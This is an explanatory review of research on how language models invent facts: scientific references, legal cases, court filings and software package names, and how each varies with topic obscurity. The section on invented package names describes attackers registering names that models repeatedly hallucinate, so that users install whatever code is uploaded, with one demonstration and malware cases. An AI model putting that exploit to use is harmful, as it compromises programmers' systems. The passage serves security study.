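HalluHard's programming results compare models with and without reasoning in both common and less common languages. Turning reasoning on in GPT-5 cut the failure rate by 22 percentage points in Scala, 13 in Elixir and 7 in R, but raised it by 6 in Python. In GPT-5.2, it cut the rate by 7 to 10 points in the three less common languages and raised it by 7 in Python. With about 150 responses per language, either rise in Python could be chance. If the pattern is real, reasoning helps most where the model's knowledge is limited. However, DeepSeek's reasoning model doesn't fit this pattern, since it did worse than the ordinary version in all four languages.

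Fan and colleagues report that, on short questions about niche and fabricated items, GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often with reasoning than without, especially on niche items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. So the combined effect of reasoning and unfamiliarity seems to depend on how a developer trained the model.

PhantomBench is suitable for studying wording and familiarity together, because Jung and Gonen asked the same four kinds of question about invented, rare and common concepts. They would also need to grade the answers about real concepts to find out whether the two causes multiply errors. Wang and colleagues found a combined effect in their small models, where training to refuse worked less well as correlations grew stronger. Work on invented references has varied the familiarity of a topic together with the detail in the prompt.

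None of these experiments asks questions about both familiar and niche subjects, each with and without pressure to answer, and counts the wrong answers in all four groups. They therefore don't test the 18-point surplus predicted in the worked example. With ten questions per group, as in Hintsanen's design, the standard error of the surplus would be about 24 points, which is larger than the surplus. About 140 questions per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting it.

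## Niche scientific questions and invented references

Invented references to scientific papers are among the easiest confabulations to count, because a paper either exists or it doesn't, and large databases list most papers. They are also easy for a model to produce. The training data contains millions of references in a few standard formats, so a model learns to write surnames and initials, then a title in the vocabulary of the field, a plausible journal, a year and some numbers. But it can't infer from the format which authors wrote which title, and it has to recall a paper's DOI exactly because DOIs are largely arbitrary.

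Suppose a model gets each of five fields (authors, title, journal, year and DOI) right 90% of the time. If a mistake in one field has no bearing on the others, the chance that the whole reference is right is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. But real mistakes aren't independent. A model that remembers a paper well tends to get everything right, and a model that has made up a title can't supply the right authors. With each field still at 90%, the whole reference could be right as rarely as 50% of the time, if no reference has more than one mistake, or as often as 90%, if the same references contain all the mistakes.

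### Well-studied and little-studied disorders

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether GPT-4o invents more references on less-studied subjects. In June 2025 they asked it for six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 references. The reviews covered major depressive disorder, which has a very large literature; binge eating disorder, which has a moderate one; and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance), which has a much smaller one. For each disorder, one prompt asked for a general overview and another for the evidence on digital treatments.

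The researchers then searched for all 176 references in several databases and, as a last resort, in the journal issues. They counted a reference as invented if no publication closely matched its title and authors.

| Invented references | General overview | Digital treatments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
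| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

GPT-4o invented 20% of the references overall, and far fewer for depression than for binge eating disorder or body dysmorphic disorder. Asking a narrower question had no consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented many more references when asked the narrower question than when asked for a general overview. For body dysmorphic disorder, it invented slightly fewer, but that difference could easily be chance.

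GPT-4o also made mistakes in references to real papers. The share of its references that were both real and free of mistakes was 60% for depression, 43% for binge eating disorder and 21% for body dysmorphic disorder.

These mistakes strongly tended to occur together in the same references. Linardon and colleagues checked up to eight fields in each real reference and found error rates from 15% for the authors to 38% for the DOI. If the mistakes had been independent, about 10% of these references would have been entirely correct. The actual figure was 55%, not far below the 64% that had no mistake in the DOI.

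The cause of the difference between disorders is less certain. The researchers ran each prompt once on one model, so the results rest on six texts, and their significance tests treat references from the same text as independent. The prompts also required at least 20 references, regardless of how many suitable papers exist. The researchers say that more than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen have done so for binge eating disorder, and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o therefore had few papers to cite on the narrower subjects, and the quota may have led it to invent references. It fell short of the quota only once, with 17 references on digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder, which may be why it invented fewer there than expected.

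### Newer models and web search

In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short literature reviews. *AI-assisted peer review* reports that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. GPT-4o's rate of 20% is no better than GPT-4's, although the subjects were different.

More recent models still invent references when they rely on memory. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three of them in March 2026 on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as brain injuries and strokes. They switched off web search, asked each model for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten subjects, and told it not to make anything up. Two specialists then checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written them.

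| Model | Invented | Real paper, with mistakes | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| GPT-5.3 | 27% | 42% | 31% |
| Grok-4 | 50% | 23% | 27% |

Seifi and Seyfi couldn't determine why DeepSeek did so much better. They suggest that models invented more references where the literature is thin or its terminology inconsistent. Across the three models, half of the references on combined methods of brain monitoring were invented, compared with 7% on managing blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, which several large trials have studied. But Seifi and Seyfi proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and each model answered only once per subject. Some of the recent papers they asked for may also have appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff.

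If thin literature were the main cause, different models should invent references most often on the same subjects. Across the ten subjects, the invention rates of GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 correlate at only 0.17. The correlation rises to 0.77 without one subject, persistently high pressure in the skull, on which GPT-5.3 invented seven of its ten references and Grok-4 invented none. This evidence is only suggestive, because excluding a subject that doesn't fit the pattern isn't a fair test.

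The models sometimes left out the DOI and the PubMed number instead of guessing them. Across all three models, 54% of the invented references had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others. Part of this gap arises because DeepSeek rarely omitted identifiers and rarely invented papers. The figures are 59% and 36% for GPT-5.3, and 60% and 48% for Grok-4. A missing identifier is therefore a weak sign that a reference is invented. A working DOI does not show that a reference is real, because in Linardon and colleagues' study, 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented references led to real but unrelated articles.

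Web search lets a model look up a reference instead of recalling it. In HalluHard, search removed most of the faulty references but left many claims that the cited sources didn't support. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared assistants on questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Its reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians, whereas DeepSeek invented 13 of 39 and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none, but 34 of its 40 references mentioned guidelines too vaguely for anyone to look them up. These are different products, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of search.

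### Invented references in published papers

Some of these references end up in print. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Its software flagged references it couldn't find online, and staff then checked them. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented references in about 1% of the papers, though it gives the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53.

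GPTZero also uses the report to advertise its reference checker, and it defines invented references broadly. It includes references to real papers if the authors or title have been changed in ways that are typical of language models and rare in human writing. Identifying such changes requires some guesswork. One entry on the list attributes DeepFM, a method for predicting clicks, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, with the year and conference of one of their own papers. A language model could have merged the two references, but so could a person editing a bibliography. An article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" with a nonexistent DOI is harder to explain as an editing mistake. GPTZero also didn't scan any NeurIPS papers from before ChatGPT for comparison.

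Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of the 100 references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and invented details. Ansari worked alone and relied on GPTZero's notes, so the classification isn't an independent check. Ansari also suggests that a model picked up one of the invented references from its training data, because the same reference appears in an earlier preprint. But that preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint is probably an earlier version of the same paper, and the authors may just have kept the reference.

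Academic researchers using stricter rules also found a sharp increase. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three series of conferences on language technology. Their software flagged 2,950 papers containing references whose titles it couldn't match. They then checked those references by hand, and counted one as invented only if they found no such paper, or found a similar one but at least two details were wrong. They found invented references in 295 papers, a tenth of the number the software had flagged. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from 0.3% to 2.6% of each year's papers. The researchers regard this as a minimum, but they warn that authors can also copy bad references from search engines and reference managers.

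*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) applied a similar manual check to papers on computing education and confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. In the proceedings of the field's SIGCSE symposium, the number of confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

#### Two large estimates

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from three collections of preprints (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical articles. Some titles fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as formatting errors, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched titles rose above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They estimate from these trends that the four collections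 would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

This method doesn't identify which individual references were invented, and it assumes ordinary mismatches would have stayed constant. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models, which supports their interpretation.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 individual invented references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with invented references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

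Both studies found a rapid increase, but they disagree widely about its size. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper and found an average of 1.4 invented references in each affected paper. If those averages hold for 2025, about 0.008% of the references they checked were invented, roughly a thirtieth of Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same library. One reason may be that Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number. But if about half of invented references lack both, as in Seifi and Seyfi's test, counting those would only double the figure. The true rate is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

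A third analysis suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI. Naddaf and Quill report it for *Nature* in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*. *Nature* worked on the analysis with a company called Grounded AI, according to a passage that Boing Boing quotes.

#### From a model's answer to a printed reference

These counts don't measure how often models invent references, because an invention reaches print only if an author uses it and nobody notices. Suppose that models supply 2% of references and invent a quarter of those, and that authors miss half of the inventions. Then about 0.25% of printed references (0.02 × 0.25 × 0.5) are inventions, close to Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central. The increase since 2024 could come entirely from wider use of models, even if the models have improved.

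Journals and preprint servers catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv pass moderation. They also traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85% of the invented references remained. Some invented references now have Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them, which makes them look genuine. Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title that several papers cite, so it could miss an invented title that many authors have copied.

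The invented references also follow learned correlations. The identifiable scientists listed in them have, on average, 69% more publications than those listed in comparable real references. A prominent author is a sensible guess for a paper in the field, much as a surname can help in guessing a birthplace.

### Real papers and false claims

It can be hard to tell an invented paper from a misreported one. Naddaf and Quill describe how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognize the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Whether this counts as an invention or a garbled reference to the preprint depends on how closely the titles must match.

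Readers can often still find a real paper when the reference gives the wrong page number or DOI. A correct reference to a paper that doesn't support the claim is much harder to notice, because it passes every database check and the reader has to open the paper to see the problem. Zhao and colleagues believe that this error is more common than citing nonexistent papers, but they can't count it with their method.

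Claims about scientific content are also harder to check, since no database lists every true statement about a protein or a treatment. Seifi and Seyfi cite a study in which ChatGPT recommended deep brain stimulation for raised pressure in the skull, a condition that deep brain stimulation isn't used to treat. Checking such an answer takes a specialist, even when every paper it cites is real. None of these counts would include the false answers about STARD10 either, unless the model had also cited a nonexistent paper.

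## Legal questions and invented cases

The correct answer to a legal question depends on where and when someone asks it. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled that a ban on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders was unconstitutional. That ruling did not bind courts in New York, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the ban. A model's training data may contain statements of all these positions, including sentences about Texas that were accurate in 2023 and have no sign that they are now out of date.

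Most court decisions are also niche, because later judges and commentators do not often discuss them. Famous and obscure decisions are cited in the same form. *Brown v. Board of Education* is 347 U.S. 483, meaning page 483 of volume 347 of the *U.S. Reports*. As with a DOI, a model can easily learn the form but has to recall the numbers. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks invented cases in court documents, says models produce fake citations easily because the format is regular. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), he added that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to check that one exists is to look it up.

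### Errors by court, prominence and age

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the most direct early measurement of how errors vary with the obscurity of a case. They sampled 5,000 decisions from each of three levels of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts below it, and the district courts, where most federal cases start. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered more than 800,000 queries from memory.

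For nine of the 14 tasks, such as naming a decision's author, the researchers compared the answers with existing records. Across these nine tasks, the share of wrong answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, and declining to answer didn't count as an error. No database held the answers to the other five, such as a case's central holding (the legal rule it established), so the researchers asked each of those questions twice and counted contradictory answers as an error. This method gives only a minimum error rate, because it misses false answers that a model repeats.

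GPT-4's results on four of the tasks show why "more obscure" doesn't always mean "more errors":

| GPT-4 | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the wrong court | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Named the wrong author | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Gave a wrong citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Declined to give a citation | 18% | 53% | 73% |
| Contradicted itself on the central holding | 60% | 83% | 77% |

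A model could score the zero in the first row without knowing the case, because the prompt included the citation and only Supreme Court decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*. The 13 appeals courts share another series and the 94 district courts share a third, so a blind guess would be wrong 92% of the time for appeals courts and 99% for district courts. GPT-4 did better than that, but some of the increase in its errors must come from having more courts to choose from.

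GPT-4 gave fewer wrong citations for lower-court cases than for Supreme Court cases, even though it also gave fewer correct ones. Subtracting the wrong and declined answers leaves 14% correct for the Supreme Court, 0.5% for the appeals courts and 0.1% for the district courts. GPT-4 declined to answer more often for the lower courts, so *a* fell while *u* rose almost to 1. GPT-3.5 rarely declined and got 94% of the district court citations wrong.

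The comparison by prominence is cleaner because it covers only Supreme Court decisions. Dahl and colleagues ranked these by PageRank, which gives a decision a high score if other high-scoring decisions cite it. The models made fewer errors on more prominent cases, and for every model except Llama 2 the error rate dropped sharply above about the 90th percentile.

Errors were most common for the Supreme Court's oldest and newest decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. The newest decisions in the sample date from 2015, years before any of these models' knowledge cutoffs, so the cutoffs can't explain the errors on them. A more likely reason is that judges and scholars had written less about recent cases. The effects of a case's age and prominence are therefore hard to separate.

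Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and nearby states, and also did well on the Second, which covers New York. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so a court's reputation evidently does not reliably predict what models have learned about its cases.

When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favored Joseph Story and PaLM 2 favored John McLean, both nineteenth-century justices. These answers look like guesses based on learned associations.

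### False premises and overconfidence

Dahl and colleagues also asked what a judge had argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote, and in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it never overruled. These are the shares of responses that accepted the premise:

| False premise | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent in a Supreme Court case | 69% | 34% | 99% | 0% |
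| Dissent in an appeals court case | 84% | 41% | 98% | 2% |
| Year of overruling | 53% | 82% | 100% | 3% |

Llama 2's success is misleading because it often replied that a real case or judge didn't exist, which the researchers scored as rejecting the premise. The question about overruling ended with "Provide the year only", which left no room to object, so the results in the last row reflect both the false premise and the pressure to answer.

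Dahl and colleagues also asked the models whether invented cases were real. GPT-3.5 accepted 66% of the invented Supreme Court cases and 97% of the invented district court cases, while GPT-4 accepted at most 7% at any level. GPT-4 also accepted 76–83% of the real cases under the same kind of prompt, so it could evidently tell most real cases from invented ones, though names such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong" may have made this easier. These figures don't support Dahl and colleagues' explanation that GPT-4 accepted few invented cases because it generally tends to deny that cases exist.

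To measure confidence, the researchers drew ten more answers to each question and checked how many agreed with the model's most likely answer. They then sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of questions in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

PaLM 2 had the lowest calibration error, at 0.057, followed by GPT-3.5 at 0.099, GPT-4 at 0.190 and Llama 2 at 0.421. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate, but its confidence was off by 19 percentage points on average, so agreement between its answers was a poor sign that they were right.

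Adjusting the confidence scores against known answers cut GPT-4's calibration error to 0.033 and Llama 2's to 0.035. Llama 2's adjusted confidence never rose above about 30%, which is appropriate for a model that is usually wrong but doesn't help a user find its few correct answers.

All these rates are for models from 2023. HalluHard found that models from 2025 still make frequent errors on legal questions, but it didn't compare cases by court, prominence or age. Calderon and colleagues' results on obscure Wikipedia facts suggest that prominence would still have some effect.

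### Research tools that retrieve documents

Legal publishers sell tools that search a database of legal documents and give the results to a language model, which writes an answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, in principle solves the problem of rare cases, because the model can read the decision instead of recalling it.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools. (The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025.) They registered 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't pick ones the tools were known to fail:

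- 80 on general legal research, including bar exam problems
- 70 whose answers depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law
- 30 on simple facts about cases, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise

Lawyers graded every response by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim it was cited for. A refusal, or a correct answer without a citation for its key claims, counted as incomplete. A separate grader agreed with the original grade on 85% of 48 sampled responses.

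| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. In the fourth column, Ask Practical Law AI seems as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searches articles by the publisher's lawyers instead of the full body of case law.

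Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake. If errors were equally likely anywhere in the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its rate in the last column from 21% to about 31%. Length would therefore explain less than half of the gap between the two tools.

The tools did best on questions with false premises, contrary to what one would expect from the earlier study. But there were only 22 of these questions, and many of their premises concerned general legal doctrine rather than details of a random case. The graders also accepted a refusal as correct on these questions if the tool said it had found no relevant sources.

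#### The dispute with the vendors

Part of the dispute was over what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and when it released a second version of its tool in 2024, it explained that it was promising real links, not perfect answers. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet this standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response.

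Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test its Westlaw tool, AI-Assisted Research. It granted access only after the researchers had released their first results, which covered the company's Practical Law tool. The Westlaw tool performed no better than Practical Law.

Magesh and colleagues wanted to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and difficult but realistic questions are enough for that. A critic could also object that the questions were unusually hard, and the researchers accept that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers get wrong answers in practice, since only the vendors know what lawyers ask.

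UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17–33% as the hallucination rate for legal tools with retrieval, but the products have changed since these results were collected in the spring of 2024. beSpacific (2026) advises caution for this reason. It also notes that in April 2026 a court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. Errors therefore still occur, but this case doesn't establish how often.

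#### Misreading the right document

In many of the hallucinated responses, the document that the tool cited contradicted its answer:

| What went wrong | The tool's answer | What the cited document contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the holding | Under *Robers v. U.S.*, taking back collateral counts as the return of part of a loan (Westlaw) | The Supreme Court held the opposite |
| Confused a party with the court | In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court recognized players' rights in their digital creations (Westlaw) | The defendant had announced this policy, and the court was describing it |
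| Treated an overruled case as valid | *People v. Lopez* supports the search rule from *Arturo D.* (Lexis+ AI) | *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* |
| Left out the outcome | A Missouri law makes camping on state land a crime (Lexis+ AI) | The court struck the law down |
| Ignored a local exception | The gun ban applies in the Fifth Circuit (Practical Law) | The Fifth Circuit had held the ban unconstitutional |

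Magesh and colleagues assigned one or more causes to each hallucinated response. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, while poor retrieval contributed to 20% and 47%. Multiplying these shares by each tool's overall hallucination rate shows that poor retrieval contributed to hallucinations on about 7% of all questions for Westlaw and 8% for Lexis+ AI, and reasoning errors on about 20% and 5%. The tools differed little in how often poor retrieval contributed, so most of the difference in their hallucination rates came from errors in reasoning about the sources they retrieved.

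The researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages it had passed to the model. In some apparent misreadings, therefore, the model may never have received the crucial paragraph.

Retrieval can also make an invented item look real. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI described a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. The search had probably matched the plaintiff's name and the word "judge". The answer implied that a Judge Ellis had written the opinion, but a Judge Brinkema wrote it. Checking only that the case existed would not have caught these errors.

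### Counting invented cases in court

The best-known invented cases come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. In 2023, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases instead of correcting the record.

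*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database, collects such incidents from around the world. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. The most recent count, reported by the company Vaquill, is 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. In June, The Straits Times put the worldwide total at 1,600, including 1,116 in the United States.

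An invented case appears in Charlotin's database only if someone files the model's answer without checking it, an opponent or judge notices, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of that decision. The database doesn't count error-free filings prepared with AI, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. As with invented references in published papers, the number of recorded cases could rise just because more people use AI.

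The count can't be used to rank models either. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that the model is unidentified in most incidents. The Straits Times infers from the database that specialized legal tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots. They may be, but they would also appear in it less often if fewer people used them.

Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the database's total as 712 cases in late December 2025, and the total had reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026. The database therefore grew by about five cases a day until May, and it kept growing at about that rate until October. Yet Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third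 quarters of 2026. Both can be true if many of the cases added were older decisions. Recent quarters may also look low because some of their cases have not yet come to light.

The mix of errors in the database reflects how easy each type is to detect. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Anyone with a legal database can discover that a case doesn't exist, but noticing that a filing states the opposite of what a court held requires reading the opinion. Misrepresented cases are therefore probably more common than these figures suggest, especially as lawyers move to tools that link to real documents.

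LawDistrict also found that 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Dahl and colleagues had warned that such people face the greatest risk, because they may start from a mistaken premise and can't easily judge the answer. Their cases also tend to be in lower courts, and the models' answers were least accurate about those courts. But the 60% figure doesn't show whether they file invented cases at a higher rate than lawyers do, because we don't know how many of them use AI.

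## New products, software packages and company policies

A chatbot can lack a fact about a product or policy for three reasons. The product may be newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, like a phone that went on sale last month. Few people may discuss the product, like an industrial pump, even if its manual is online. Or the fact may never have been published, like a company's rule for when its staff can waive a fee. A model can only get that rule from the company, for example in the instructions given to a customer service chatbot.

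Nobody seems to have published a careful test of how chatbots answer questions about consumer products launched after their training cutoffs. The evidence comes instead from software, where a package or function either exists or doesn't, and from facts tied to a date, such as monthly inflation figures.

### Guessing from similar products

A model that hasn't learned a fact about a new product or company policy was usually still trained on a lot of text about similar ones. A new phone shares its maker, naming scheme and most of its features with last year's phone, and one shop's return policy looks much like another's. So the model's most probable answer is whatever was true of the older or better-known product or policy.

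A model that answers questions about a new product by describing the previous version is often right, but people tend to ask about what has changed. Suppose a new phone has 20 specifications, two of which differ from last year's. A model that describes the old phone gets 10% of the specifications wrong. If buyers are five times as likely to ask about each changed specification as about each unchanged one, 10 of every 28 questions concern a change, so the model gets about 36% of the questions wrong.

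A new product's name can also look familiar, because it often just adds the next number to a well-known series. Ferrando and colleagues found that recognizing a name can suppress a refusal, so a model may answer more readily about a new phone from a famous maker than about one from an unknown brand, though nobody has tested this on product names. The model can also make the opposite mistake and answer that a real product doesn't exist.

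### Invented package names

Programmers use packages, bundles of reusable code that anyone can download from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A program must refer to each package by its exact name, and it fails if no package with that name exists.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in these two languages. About half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in the responses. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones would suit the task. Then they looked up every name in the registries.

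Of the 2.23 million package names that the models gave, 19.7% didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for the three GPT models and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%. The models invented 205,474 different names.

Spracklen and colleagues then took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. This sample favors persistent names, because each had already appeared once. Many invented names are therefore stable errors, which Farquhar and colleagues' narrow definition of confabulation would exclude.

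This persistence creates a security risk, because an attacker can register an invented name and wait for people to install it. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models repeatedly recommending a package called "huggingface-cli", when the correct name was "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published a harmless package under the wrong name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name, as Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter account of their study.

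#### Where the names come from

Few of the invented package names were spelling mistakes. Only 13% were within two characters of a real Python package's name, and 49% differed by six or more. Just 0.17% were the names of deleted packages.

About 9% of the Python package names that models invented were real JavaScript packages, which Spracklen and colleagues attribute to models confusing the two languages. Some of these matches may be coincidences. npm, the JavaScript registry, had 37 times as many matches as Rust's package registry, but it is also 20 to 30 times as large, so an invented name is much more likely to match a package there by chance.

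Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, tested 11 models on Python, JavaScript and Rust. For each language they combined 13 tasks with seven ways of asking and ran every prompt five times, which gives 455 responses per model. The share of responses with at least one invented package ranged from 0.22% (one response) to 46.15%. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because a response that names nine real packages and one invented one scores 10% by Spracklen's measure and 100% by Krishna's. Several of the tasks were also obscure, such as drawing a schematic on a computer from the 1970s.

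Krishna and colleagues also counted a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's cutoff. The rule is sensible because the model can't have learned the name, and a user who installs the package gets whatever someone has since uploaded under that name.

The study's most informative comparison is between two models with the same pretraining. Llama 3.1 70B invented packages in 23% of its responses, averaged over the three languages. Nemotron, a version further trained by NVIDIA, where three of the study's four researchers work, did so in under 2%. Both models should have learned about the same packages, so the difference presumably comes from post-training. Nemotron may have recognized gaps in its knowledge, or it may just have written code that needs fewer packages, which would also lower the rate.

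Models seem to hallucinate more in less common programming languages, as HalluHard's results also suggest. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), going from the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to the 6.7-billion one cut the share of invented packages from 36% to 13% in Python, but only from 49% to 45% in Rust. A made-up name is less likely to exist in Rust's smaller registry, which could explain the higher rate but not why the larger model barely improved. A shortage of Rust training data could explain both.

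#### The same prompts in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen's prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. Churilov concludes that these models match the best commercial models of 2024. But the comparison is rough, because the new study took names only from install commands and import statements and didn't ask the models to list packages.

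The name in an import statement can also differ from the package's name. Earlier versions of the study counted some correct statements of this kind as inventions. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate of invention by about a fifth.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These make up under 5% of the different invented names but, judging by the published totals, 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Just over half differ by one character from a real package's name. Churilov suggests that the models learned the names from tutorials that refer to a package informally, or extended a naming convention too far. Attackers have so far made little use of invented names. About 1% of all the invented names appeared in a registry within six months, at least one with malware.

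The new results also help to separate the effect of newness from that of rarity. Half of Spracklen's prompts concerned topics popular in 2023, and the models of that time invented packages at a rate about 10% higher on these than on the others. The models of 2026 still do worse on the 2023 prompts, and their training cutoffs can't explain this gap because their training data extends well past that year. On the Stack Overflow questions, they invented 3.1% of packages for those from 2023 and 2.3% for those from earlier years. On the generated prompts, the rates were 5.4% and 4.8%. The 2023 questions were the most popular of a single year rather than of all time, so they may be about less familiar subjects.

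### Rare and changed interfaces

A model can name a real package and still use it wrongly. Programs use a package or online service through its API, the set of functions it offers and the information, or arguments, each one requires. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) built CloudAPIBench, a test of 622 tasks that each require a particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, and checked whether models called it with the right name and arguments.

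| Valid calls | Over 100 appearances | 11–100 | 0–10 |
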